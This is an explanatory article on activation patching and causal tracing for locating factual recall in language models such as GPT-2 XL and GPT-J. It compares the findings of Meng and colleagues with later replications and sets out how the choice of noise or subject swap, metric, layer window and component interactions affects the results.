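# How far activation-patching results on factual recall generalise, and what confounds them

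## How activation patching tests where a fact is recalled

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a particular output. An experimenter runs the network on two versions of an input, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. One of its best-known uses is to find where a language model recalls a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model will usually continue with "Seattle". The prompt does not say which city the tower is in, so the model's own computation has to supply that link. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where this happens using a form of activation patching that they named causal tracing. They argued that GPT-2 XL, a now-old model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls such facts in its middle layers,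 at the end of the subject's name. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different prompts, measures and models, and have not always found recall in the same place.

### Tokens, layers and facts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and a stack of layers then updates that vector step by step (GPT-2 XL has 48 layers). The running vector at each token position is the residual stream: every layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, slightly simplified, the state h of token i after layer l is

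h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a comes from the attention layer and m from the MLP layer ("multilayer perceptron", a small two-layer network). The attention layer has several heads and moves information between token positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer processes each position separately. So only attention can carry what the model computes at "Space Needle" to the final word "of", where the model makes its prediction. Finally, the model turns the last token's state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

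Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Meng and colleagues took their triples from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that they built to test edits to a model's facts. Later studies also use it for patching. They started from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings for each relation. Each CounterFact record holds a prompt, the true object, a false object to replace it, two paraphrases of the prompt, and up to ten prompts about neighbouring subjects with the same true object. In one record, the prompt is about the headquarters of Gazi University, the true object is Ankara, the false object is Glasgow, and the neighbouring subjects include the Turkish Historical Society. The dataset has 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, so many records share an answer.

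A given model may not be able to complete every fact in the dataset, so Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue the prompts and counted a fact as "known" if the generated text named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They then sampled 1,000 of these facts. The correct token had an average probability of only 27.0% in this sample, so a fact can count as "known" even when the model assigns the right answer a low probability.

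### Three runs on one prompt

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the numbers for the Space Needle prompt, so that prompt is a convenient example to work through.

In the clean run, the model receives the unmodified prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves the model's internal states.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The words "is in the city of" stay intact, so the next word should still be a city, but the model has lost most of the information about which landmark the sentence is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

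The patched run starts from the same damaged prompt. At one token and layer, the experimenter replaces the damaged state with the state saved from the clean run, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual. (In the printed example, the patch covers the MLPs in ten adjacent layers at one token.) If the model predicts "Seattle" again, the restored states carried enough information about the Space Needle for the rest of the model to produce the answer.

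Suppose the patched run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.40. This value is invented, but it is within the range of the published plot, whose colour scale has marks up to 0.5. The patch would then have raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.40, an effect of 0.399 out of a possible 0.922.

The experimenter repeats this patch for every token and every layer, then plots the effects as a grid. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model that Hase and colleagues mainly used, has 28 layers, so these nine tokens require 252 patched runs. Because the noise is random, Meng and colleagues also repeated the process ten times for each text with fresh noise. Published grids usually show averages over hundreds of such facts.

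### What the effect sizes measure

Write P(clean), P(corrupted) and P(patched) for the probability of the right answer in the three runs. The indirect effect, the measure that Meng and colleagues used, is

indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)

Probability can't fall below zero, which limits how well it measures negative effects. In the Space Needle case, no patch can lower the probability by more than 0.001, so a component that works against the right answer looks the same as one that does nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found this problem in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to complete "John gave a book to" with the other name mentioned earlier. Previous work had identified an attention head that makes the correct name less likely. Its effect on probability was −0.022, too close to the average head's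 to pass their threshold of two standard deviations, but the effect of the same patch did pass when measured in logits.

A raw difference is also hard to compare across facts, because some start with a much larger gap between the clean and corrupted runs than others. Hase and colleagues therefore divide by the gap:

fraction restored = (P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

With the invented value this comes to 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43. The fraction doesn't show how far the noise lowered the probability. If the drop had been only from 0.05 to 0.04, a patch that added half a percentage point would count as restoring half the fact.

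A further problem with both measures is that probability does not rise evenly as the logits rise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In the Space Needle example, the invented patch covers 43% of the distance between the corrupted and the clean run when measured in probability, but about 69% when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A weaker patch that covered half the distance in log-odds would reach a probability of only about 0.10, and its fraction restored would be about 0.11, which would barely show on a heat map.

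The logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, avoids this distortion because it stays on the logit scale. Zhang and Nanda's example corrupts "The Eiffel Tower is in" by swapping in "The Colosseum", so the right answer is "Paris" and the wrong one "Rome". With LD for the logit difference in each run, the normalised version is

normalised logit difference = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

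Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" because it cancels out the effect of a component that raises the logits of all cities equally, and because it can detect a component that lowers "Paris". But the difference can go up either because "Paris" gained or because "Rome" lost. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the corrupted run probably puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its output will look like a partial recovery. They suggest checking the two answers separately. The measure also needs a wrong answer to subtract, and random noise does not supply one, so Zhang and Nanda had to use "Rome" from the subject swap when they scored the noised runs.

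Normalised logit differences remain standard practice according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), but *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) cautions that the normalised score need not lie between 0 and 1. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) normalised the correct token's logit in a similar way. On factual queries, it found an average recovery of about 1 at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B, including the earliest, so these scores don't help identify which layer matters. On control queries, the average was 1.38.

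Answers longer than one token pose a separate problem, because scoring only the first token can count a partial match as the answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read bar charts, instead sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and applies the same kind of formula to the totals.

### Restoring a clean state, inserting a corrupted one

The patches described so far copy states from the clean run into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a clean state is enough to restore the right answer under that corruption. An experimenter can also do the reverse, which they call noising, and copy a corrupted state into a clean run. This tests whether the model needs the clean state to keep giving the right answer. Despite its name, noising does not require Gaussian noise.

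These can disagree even in a circuit of three components. Suppose components A and B feed a component C, which writes "Seattle" into the residual stream. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

| How C works | Restore A in the corrupted run | Insert corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | B is still off, so "Seattle" stays lost | A is off, so "Seattle" is lost |
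| C needs A or B | A is on, so "Seattle" returns | B is still on, so "Seattle" stays |

An experimenter who only restored clean states would wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant in the first case, and one who only inserted corrupted states would wrongly conclude the same in the second. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that inserting corrupted states recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoring clean states does the reverse. The paper adds a third case, where C is the sum of A and B and either method finds both.

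Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function. Some attention heads contribute little until another head fails, then perform part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. A knockout, which sets a component's output to zero, would then show only about 30% of the component's normal contribution.

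A successful restoration also gives only limited evidence of where a fact is recalled. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because the saved value already contains the results of the clean head below it. Restoring only the head has no effect. Inserting corrupted states identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. So when a clean state in layer 15 brings back "Seattle", the model may have recalled the fact in layer 15 or in any earlier layer.

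Causal tracing adds noise to the subject and then restores hidden states from a clean run. The 2022 result is therefore evidence about which restored states are enough to recover the correct answer when the subject is noised. It does not establish whether GPT-2 XL needs those states in an undamaged run.

Neither direction of patching reveals anything about components that behave alike on both prompts. If the corrupted prompt replaces Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of", patching will find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss whatever part of the model determines that the answer should be a country, because that part behaves the same way in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise keeping track of what the corrupted prompt changes and what it leaves alone, and claiming nothing beyond the kind of prompt tested.

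### The choices behind a patching result

The first thing to check is how the prompt was corrupted. The usual methods are Gaussian noising and swapping the subject for another, and Zhang and Nanda found that switching between them can largely change the map of where a fact appears to be recalled. The replacement subject must have the same number of tokens as the original, or the positions no longer line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) drops every example where the token counts differ, so its patching results apply to a narrower set of inputs.

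Experimenters also choose which token position and which component to patch. A study that patches only the last subject token can't show whether patching another token would have worked as well. Patching the whole residual stream at a position replaces everything earlier layers have written there, whereas patching one MLP layer's output replaces only that layer's contribution.

Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP output at a time generally had negligible effects, so they restored a window of ten adjacent layers together. Hase and colleagues used five by default. Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of restoring a window with the sum of its layers' separate effects, and found that the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large for windows of three, five and ten layers. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the window may just keep corrupted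 information from flowing through the patched layers. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole and can't be attributed to the layer at its centre.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and checking where the results conflict. In those cases, they trust the logit difference most.

Papers differ in the facts they test. Hase and colleagues kept 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Zhang and Nanda needed prompts that could be paired for subject swaps, so they assembled 145 pairs, on which GPT-2 XL was right only 49.0% of the time. Meng and colleagues had filtered for correct answers, so a difference between their map and Zhang and Nanda's may come partly from the choice of facts, not just the method.

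Finally, the noise has to match the scale of the model's embeddings, and layer numbers are not directly comparable across models. Layer 17 is about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL but well past the middle of GPT-J.

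## The 2022 result: middle layers at the end of the subject

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. They used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. The average gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which they call the total effect, was 18.6 percentage points. Noise a third as strong left too small a gap to trace. The table compares the average indirect effects with the total effect.

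| Restored from the clean run | Token | Peak layer | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten MLP layers | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention layers | Last subject token | – | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten attention layers | Last token of the prompt | 32 | 8.0 points | 43% |

Each share is the effect divided by 18.6, and the 8.0 is a reported 16.5% minus the corrupted probability. For MLP and attention layers, the peak layer is the middle of a ten-layer window, so the MLP peak at 17 covers layers 13 to 22 of 48. The 8.7 is uncertain because it implies an average probability of 17.2% after the patch, while the paper's appendix gives 15.0%, which would make the effect only 6.5 points.

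These averages also hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the average probability rose to 19.5%. Picking the best MLP window anywhere in the prompt raised it to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Picking the best of many results inflates both numbers somewhat, but facts clearly don't all peak at the same layer or at the last subject token. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" matters and "Electric" does not. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word seems to be "Madame", so the model may be guessing from a French title.

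### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues call the peak at the last subject token the early site and the peak at the prompt's last token the late site. The late site follows almost entirely from the model's architecture. The model computes its prediction from the last token's final state, so restoring that state recovers the clean answer however damaged the other states are. The noise falls only on the subject's tokens, so information about the subject has to reach the last token through attention. Some attention layers there were therefore bound to have an effect, and the experiment only had to identify them.

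The early site was the new finding. Restoring one vector at layer 15, about a third of the way up the model, recovers nearly half of the lost probability. No single vector at that layer would have recovered much if information about the subject had spread to the following words within the first few layers. The last subject token is a plausible site because it is the only token in the name that can attend to all the others.

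The last subject token is also the last token to receive noise, which might have produced the peak by itself. Meng and colleagues checked this by also adding noise to the word after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat but stayed at the last subject token.

A large effect from patching a whole hidden state does not show that the model has recalled the fact by that point. The state might only encode that the subject is the Space Needle, leaving later layers to look up the city. The difference between the MLP and attention results is more informative, because it suggests that the MLP layers contribute something at this token. Meng and colleagues tested this further by severing the MLP layers.

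### Severing the MLP layers

For the severing test, Meng and colleagues first recorded the MLP outputs at a given token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state at that token, as before, but held the MLP outputs there at their recorded values. The clean state could still affect the answer through the residual stream and attention, but not by changing the MLP outputs at that token.

States in the lowest layers lost their effect under this treatment, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention layers in the same way did not produce this change. This suggests that a clean state from a low layer has little effect until the middle MLP layers have processed it, and that a state from a higher layer already includes their output. An ordinary trace can't establish this because it doesn't freeze any layers.

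One weakness of the test is that a frozen MLP layer still adds an output computed from a garbled name, which may counteract the clean state. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also argues that severing does not suppress attention's influence enough to measure its contribution. That study instead blocked each module's output directly. In models based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, it found that early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject token.

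Based on the traces and the severing test, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector encoding the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. In their account, these outputs add up over the middle layers, and attention in the higher layers copies the total to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

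In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model computes the state at the end of "Space Needle" without access to the words that follow. The state would be the same if the rest of the prompt were about when the tower opened. The MLP layers at that position therefore can't use the later words to select the city, so the hypothesis has to be that they retrieve multiple properties of the subject.

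### The first replications

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. They set the noise at 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX to match the size of each model's embeddings. They reused the GPT-2 XL prompts but dropped those where the larger model predicted a different word. This changes the model while keeping the facts, wording and kind of corruption nearly the same.

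They judged the traces similar from plots of the average effects. In both models, MLP layers play a large role at an early site at the last subject token, and attention dominates at the last token of the prompt. GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) and GPT-2 Large (774 million) also have an MLP peak at the early site, though the peak layer varies between models.

In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers has a more visible effect at the last subject token than it does in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models. Alternatively, a model with fewer layers may have to combine the parts of the subject's name within one or two layers.

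Studies have used different noise levels even for the same model. Hase and colleagues used 0.094 for GPT-J, nearly four times the value in the 2022 appendix, so the two sets of GPT-J traces may not be directly comparable.

Newer studies have found the two sites well outside the GPT family. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models that fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In all four, MLP layers dominate an early site at the last subject token, and attention dominates a late site where the answer goes. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in one such model, LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer assembles the state that the early MLP layers then use. This fits the second explanation for GPT-J better than the first, although LLaDA-8B is a very different kind of model.

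### A second method: cutting attention

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) left the prompt intact and stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. They blocked this attention over nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

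Blocking the last token's attention to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the drop occurred at earlier layers. Part of the effect is unrelated to facts, because predictions in these models get worse whenever the last token can't attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. When the last token could still attend to the first, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%.

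Geva and colleagues also tested the early site in GPT-2 XL by blocking every subject token except one. The prediction usually survived if they left the last subject token open, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if they blocked that token. The last token of the prompt therefore seems to rely on the last subject token even when no noise has been added to the input.

From these and other experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall as three steps.

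The first is subject enrichment. They took the calculation that turns a model's final state into scores for each word and applied it to states in the middle of the model, at the last subject token. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Across many subjects, they measured the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

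The second step, relation propagation, carries information from words such as "is in the city of" to the last token. The main evidence is that blocking those words disrupts the prediction at earlier layers than blocking the subject does. The effect appears only when a window of several layers is blocked. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 XL, the probability did not change significantly.

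In the third step, attribute extraction, attention at the last token extracts the answer from the enriched subject representation. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject representation, so attention does more than copy the top word from it.

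This account supports the 2022 picture on the token position and on the role of MLP layers there. It differs on where the facts are. Geva and colleagues found much of the enrichment in early MLP layers, not just the middle ones, and they also found facts in attention weights. In 30.2% of the GPT-2 XL cases where attention extracted the answer, the weights of some attention head already linked one of the subject's tokens to it. (Some of these links look more like guesses than facts: one head connects "Sven" with "Swedish".)

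Although the two papers used separate methods, their agreement is also narrow, because both drew their prompts from CounterFact and studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Reading words out of intermediate states is only an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. Blocking attention in some layers doesn't undo transfers in earlier layers, so information about the subject may already have reached other tokens.

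### From a restored state to a stored fact

In their paper, Meng and colleagues present their account of MLP recall as a hypothesis to test. On their project page, they say they discovered that factual associations are in "MLP module parameters", meaning the weights. Drawing that conclusion from a restored state requires several inferences, and the tracing experiment supports only some of them.

| Claim | Does the 2022 tracing experiment test it? |
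|---|---|
| Restoring this state makes the right answer more likely when the subject is noised | Yes |
| MLP layers at the last subject token help turn the name into something later layers can use | Partly, by severing |
| The model needs those MLP layers when the prompt is intact | No |
| The fact is there and nowhere else | No |
| The weights of those MLP layers store the fact | No |

Testing the third claim would require disabling the MLP layers in an otherwise clean run and measuring the probability of the answer. Geva and colleagues zeroed MLP layers, but they counted related words in the subject's state instead of measuring that probability. The 2026 study of masked diffusion models included an MLP knockout, and its results pointed to the same early-to-middle layers at the last subject token.

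If a large effect is supposed to show where a fact is located, the fourth claim fails on the 2022 numbers alone. Restoring ten attention layers at the end of the prompt recovers more of the probability than restoring ten MLP layers at the end of the subject. Meng and colleagues reasonably interpret the late attention layers as copying information that the model retrieved earlier, but they base this on their wider account of the model, not on the size of the effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports a claim about its average effect on the prompts tested. It does not show that the component is the only one that could account for the behaviour.

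The evidence supports the last claim least directly, because tracing replaces activations and leaves the weights unchanged. An MLP layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights. The middle MLP layers might only combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of one particular landmark, while the weights of a later attention head link that landmark to Seattle. Restoring the MLP outputs would still recover "Seattle", and severing them would still prevent restored early states from doing so. The attention heads that Geva and colleagues found suggest that something like this happens for some facts, but the enriched subject states suggest that MLP layers often add more than the subject's identity.

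Meng and colleagues separately tested whether MLP weights store facts, by editing those weights with a method called ROME. Hase and colleagues later found that the size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit to that layer will work.

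## Noise or a different subject: the choice of corrupted baseline

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP part of the GPT-2 XL experiment with both Gaussian noise and subject swaps. If the early site reflects how the model recalls facts in general, it should appear with either kind of corruption. But the clear peak in the middle MLP layers disappeared with subject swaps.

### The re-test on GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda drew their 145 prompt pairs from the facts that Meng and colleagues released. The two prompts in a pair have different answers. For example, one pair is about the cities where the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple stand (Paris and Kyoto), and another is about the sports of Honus Wagner and Don Shula (baseball and American football). Each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one.

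The paper's main text gives 49.0% as GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these pairs, but an appendix gives the same figure as the average probability of the correct token. The appendix is probably right, because it lists the figure next to the average logit difference, 6.85. If so, GPT-2 XL assigns the correct token a higher average probability on these facts than on the 1,000 in the 2022 sample, where the average was 27.0%.

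Zhang and Nanda corrupted each subject by adding noise or swapping in a different subject, then restored the clean MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of three, five or ten layers. With a five-layer window, the effects under noise peak clearly around layer 16, close to the original peak, but that peak does not stand out under swaps. Across window sizes, the noise peak is two to five times as high as the swap peak, and it is higher in both probability and logit difference. GPT-2 Large shows the same disparity.

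This comparison holds the model, the facts and the patched layers fixed, so the difference must come from the type of corruption. Noise and subject swaps may remove different information, or noise may disrupt the model's computation.

### What each corruption removes

A patch can only restore what the corruption has changed. The table shows three ways to corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The second is a real pair from the dataset. The third is invented, without regard to the need for equal token counts.

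| Corrupted subject | What the corrupted run still contains | What a clean state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower with heavy noise | The question asks for a city | The subject is a landmark, it is in France, it is in Paris |
| Kinkakuji Temple, Kyoto | The question asks for a city, the subject is a landmark | It is in France, it is in Paris |
| Fourvière Basilica, Lyon | The question asks for a city, the subject is a landmark, it is in France | It is in Paris |

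Suppose one MLP layer marks the subject as a landmark, a second adds that it is in France, and a third adds that it is in Paris. If the subject is corrupted with noise, restoring any of the three layers could make "Paris" more likely. Swapping in a Kyoto landmark instead hides the first layer's contribution, because that layer does much the same thing in both runs. Swapping in a Lyon landmark hides the first two layers' contributions for the same reason. All three results could be accurate, but only the Lyon swap isolates the layer that distinguishes Paris from another French city.

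Noise removes nearly all of the properties that Geva and colleagues found in the enriched subject state, while swapping in a different subject removes only those that differ between the two subjects. One would therefore expect a higher MLP peak under noise even if the noise had no harmful side effects.

Unlike noise, a swap also adds evidence for a specific wrong answer. After the Kyoto swap, every state that the experimenter does not restore still carries information about Kinkakuji Temple, which works against the restored state.

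An experimenter can also change the prompt while keeping the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda give two examples for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching against an Italian version shows where the model represents the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows what determines which attribute the model recalls. They advise small changes when exploring a model. To confirm a proposed mechanism, they advise a wider set of prompts that varies everything the mechanism is supposed to depend on.

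### Does noise disrupt the model?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also puts the model in states unlike those that occurred in training, so its components stop working normally. Their main evidence comes from GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work on this task had identified several kinds of attention head. Name-mover heads attend from the last token to a name and copy it. S-inhibition heads largely determine which name the name-mover heads copy.

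Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. In the clean run, the name movers place 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After the swap, the pattern is the same with the names reversed. After noise, the name movers split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

Split attention alone is weak evidence of disruption, because a model that works normally but can't tell which name is repeated might also divide its attention. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs is a more informative test. After a swap, this brings back the full normalised logit difference (1.04, where 1 is the clean run). After noise, it restores only 0.49, and the name movers' attention does not return to its normal pattern. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise sends further corrupted information to the name movers,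 which the restored heads can't correct.

They also found that under noise, patching gives head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) a negative effect, so it appears to make the answer worse. On clean prompts this head helps the model answer by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling the repetition. The negative effect is clear in probability and KL divergence (how far the whole output distribution is from the clean one) but smaller in logit difference. It does not occur with swaps. The head reads the noised embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise.

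Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. It shows that noise can break a known mechanism in GPT-2 small on a task that involves copying a name from the prompt, but it doesn't establish that a similar breakdown produced the layer-16 peak for factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

Two further tasks support the suspicion to different degrees. In the first, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45, and the swap changes 45 to 01. Noise and swaps identify mostly different heads, and the heads found with swaps agree better with earlier detailed studies. In the second, a four-layer model completes Python documentation. Noise again gives messy results under most measures, but both corruptions identify the same two heads as important.

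The choice of word to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", all six combinations of corruption method and measure missed at least two of the three name movers. Five of the six found all three when the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted instead.

### Where swaps give the sharper peak

Zhang and Nanda say they are not claiming that results obtained with noise are illusory or inflated. Noise also does not always give the sharper map. They gave GPT-J two solved arithmetic problems followed by a third to solve, and either added noise to the numbers in the third or swapped them for other random numbers. They then restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times as concentrated with swapped numbers as with noise. For multiplication, the concentration was nearly the same with both methods.

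An earlier study of arithmetic had reported an even sharper peak with swaps. Zhang and Nanda reproduced it and traced much of it to the measure, which includes this term:

relative gain = (P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / P(corrupted)

Swapping the subject usually leaves the right answer with a tiny probability, P(corrupted). A patch that raises this probability from 0.001 to 0.011 has a relative gain of 10, while one that raises it from 0.100 to 0.110 has a relative gain of only 0.1, although both add one percentage point. Noise usually leaves the right answer with a higher probability than a swap does, so relative gain peaks at a much lower value.

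Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps whenever suitable pairs exist, and noise only as a fallback. Heimersheim and Nanda add that results from noise are very sensitive to its strength. The model can still recover the correct answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than the 2022 setting. A study that uses noise therefore has to show that the noise was strong enough to remove the answer, but stronger noise moves the embeddings further from the model's normal inputs.

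### Probability and logit difference disagree

The choice of measure also affects the factual map. Zhang and Nanda extended their GPT-2 XL experiment to all token positions and summed the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
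| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token dominates when patching effects are measured in probability. With logit difference, it leads only slightly when the subject is swapped, and the middle tokens have a larger total effect when noise is added. Probability also tends to favour the last subject token in GPT-J.

Probability does not rise evenly with the logits, so a patch's effect on probability depends on the starting point, which differs between swaps and noise. The clean logit difference averages 6.85 across the 145 pairs. Each prompt also serves as its partner's corrupted version, so the average after a swap is −6.85. A patch that restores a quarter of the distance between the two would bring the logit difference to about −3.4. If the two answers were the only possible outputs, the probability of the right one would rise from 0.1% to about 3%.

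Now suppose that noise makes the two answers equally likely, with a logit difference of 0. A patch that restores a quarter of the distance to 6.85 brings the difference to 1.7, and the probability rises from 50% to about 85%. Both patches score 0.25 in normalised logit difference, but the earlier patch adds 3 percentage points and this one adds 35.

Real models spread probability over many more words, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the bias. The bias also can't explain the whole difference between noise and swaps, because the peak under noise is also higher when measured by logit difference.

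### Windows, single layers and interactions

The height of the peak also depends on the tracing window. Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window's layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than summing the layers' separate effects, whether the corruption was noise or a different subject, and across all window sizes and measures.

When layers are patched one at a time, even noise gives only a weak peak at layer 15, and swapping in a different subject gives a weak peak or none. The pronounced peak in GPT-2 XL therefore depends on both noise and a multi-layer window. Zhang and Nanda suggest patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

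Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why separate effects need not add up. Let Y be the output measure. Y(restored) is its value when one clean state goes into the corrupted run, and Y(inserted) is its value when one corrupted state goes into the clean run. They define the component's interaction with the rest of the model as

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(restored) − Y(inserted) + Y(corrupted)

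The interaction is the effect of inserting a corrupted state minus the effect of restoring a clean one. In the earlier circuit, component C needs both A and B. If Y is 1 when the answer is "Seattle" and 0 otherwise, the interaction for A is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either A or B is enough for C, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the contributions of A and B add, it is 0.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction, provided the later computation is smooth:

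|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

The two changes are the distances between the clean and corrupted states, and curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear function. A corrupted prompt close to the clean one therefore leaves less room for interactions. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the rankings of all attention heads under the two directions of patching correlated at 0.92 when the corrupted prompt exchanged the names and at 0.51 when it used three unrelated names.

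Components also interact within groups. In the same task, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it more, by roughly 4.7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test factual recall or Gaussian noise, but their result gives a general reason not to read a window's effect as the sum of its layers' contributions.

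### Replacing the subject with a trained constant

Swaps need matched pairs, which may be hard or impossible to construct for some tasks. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a baseline that needs none. They observe that replacing a state can harm a model through deletion, which removes information the model needs, and through spoofing, which adds misleading information. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or may give later layers a combination that did not occur in training. A measure of importance should capture deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

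Their method replaces a component's value with a constant a*, chosen so that the model's output stays as close as possible to the original on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X with the component set to a), M(X))]

Here M is the model, X is a random prompt from the task, E is the average over prompts, and L measures the difference between two outputs. No replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage on average than a*. This includes random replacements, because they amount to choosing among constants, and by definition no constant does better than a*.

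On the name-completion task, the median component was 11% as important under this method as when it was set to zero, and 33% as important as when it was set to its average value. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage from those two more common knockouts. This method reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, since even the best constant may carry some misleading information.

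Li and Janson studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by replacing the subject's token embeddings with a constant, then restoring clean attention or MLP outputs as in causal tracing. They trained the constant on 60% of the facts to maximise the restoration's success, and tested on the rest. Because the constant is the same for every subject, it carries no information about which one the prompt names, whereas Gaussian noise is added to the original embeddings and can leave some of that information intact. On the test facts, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

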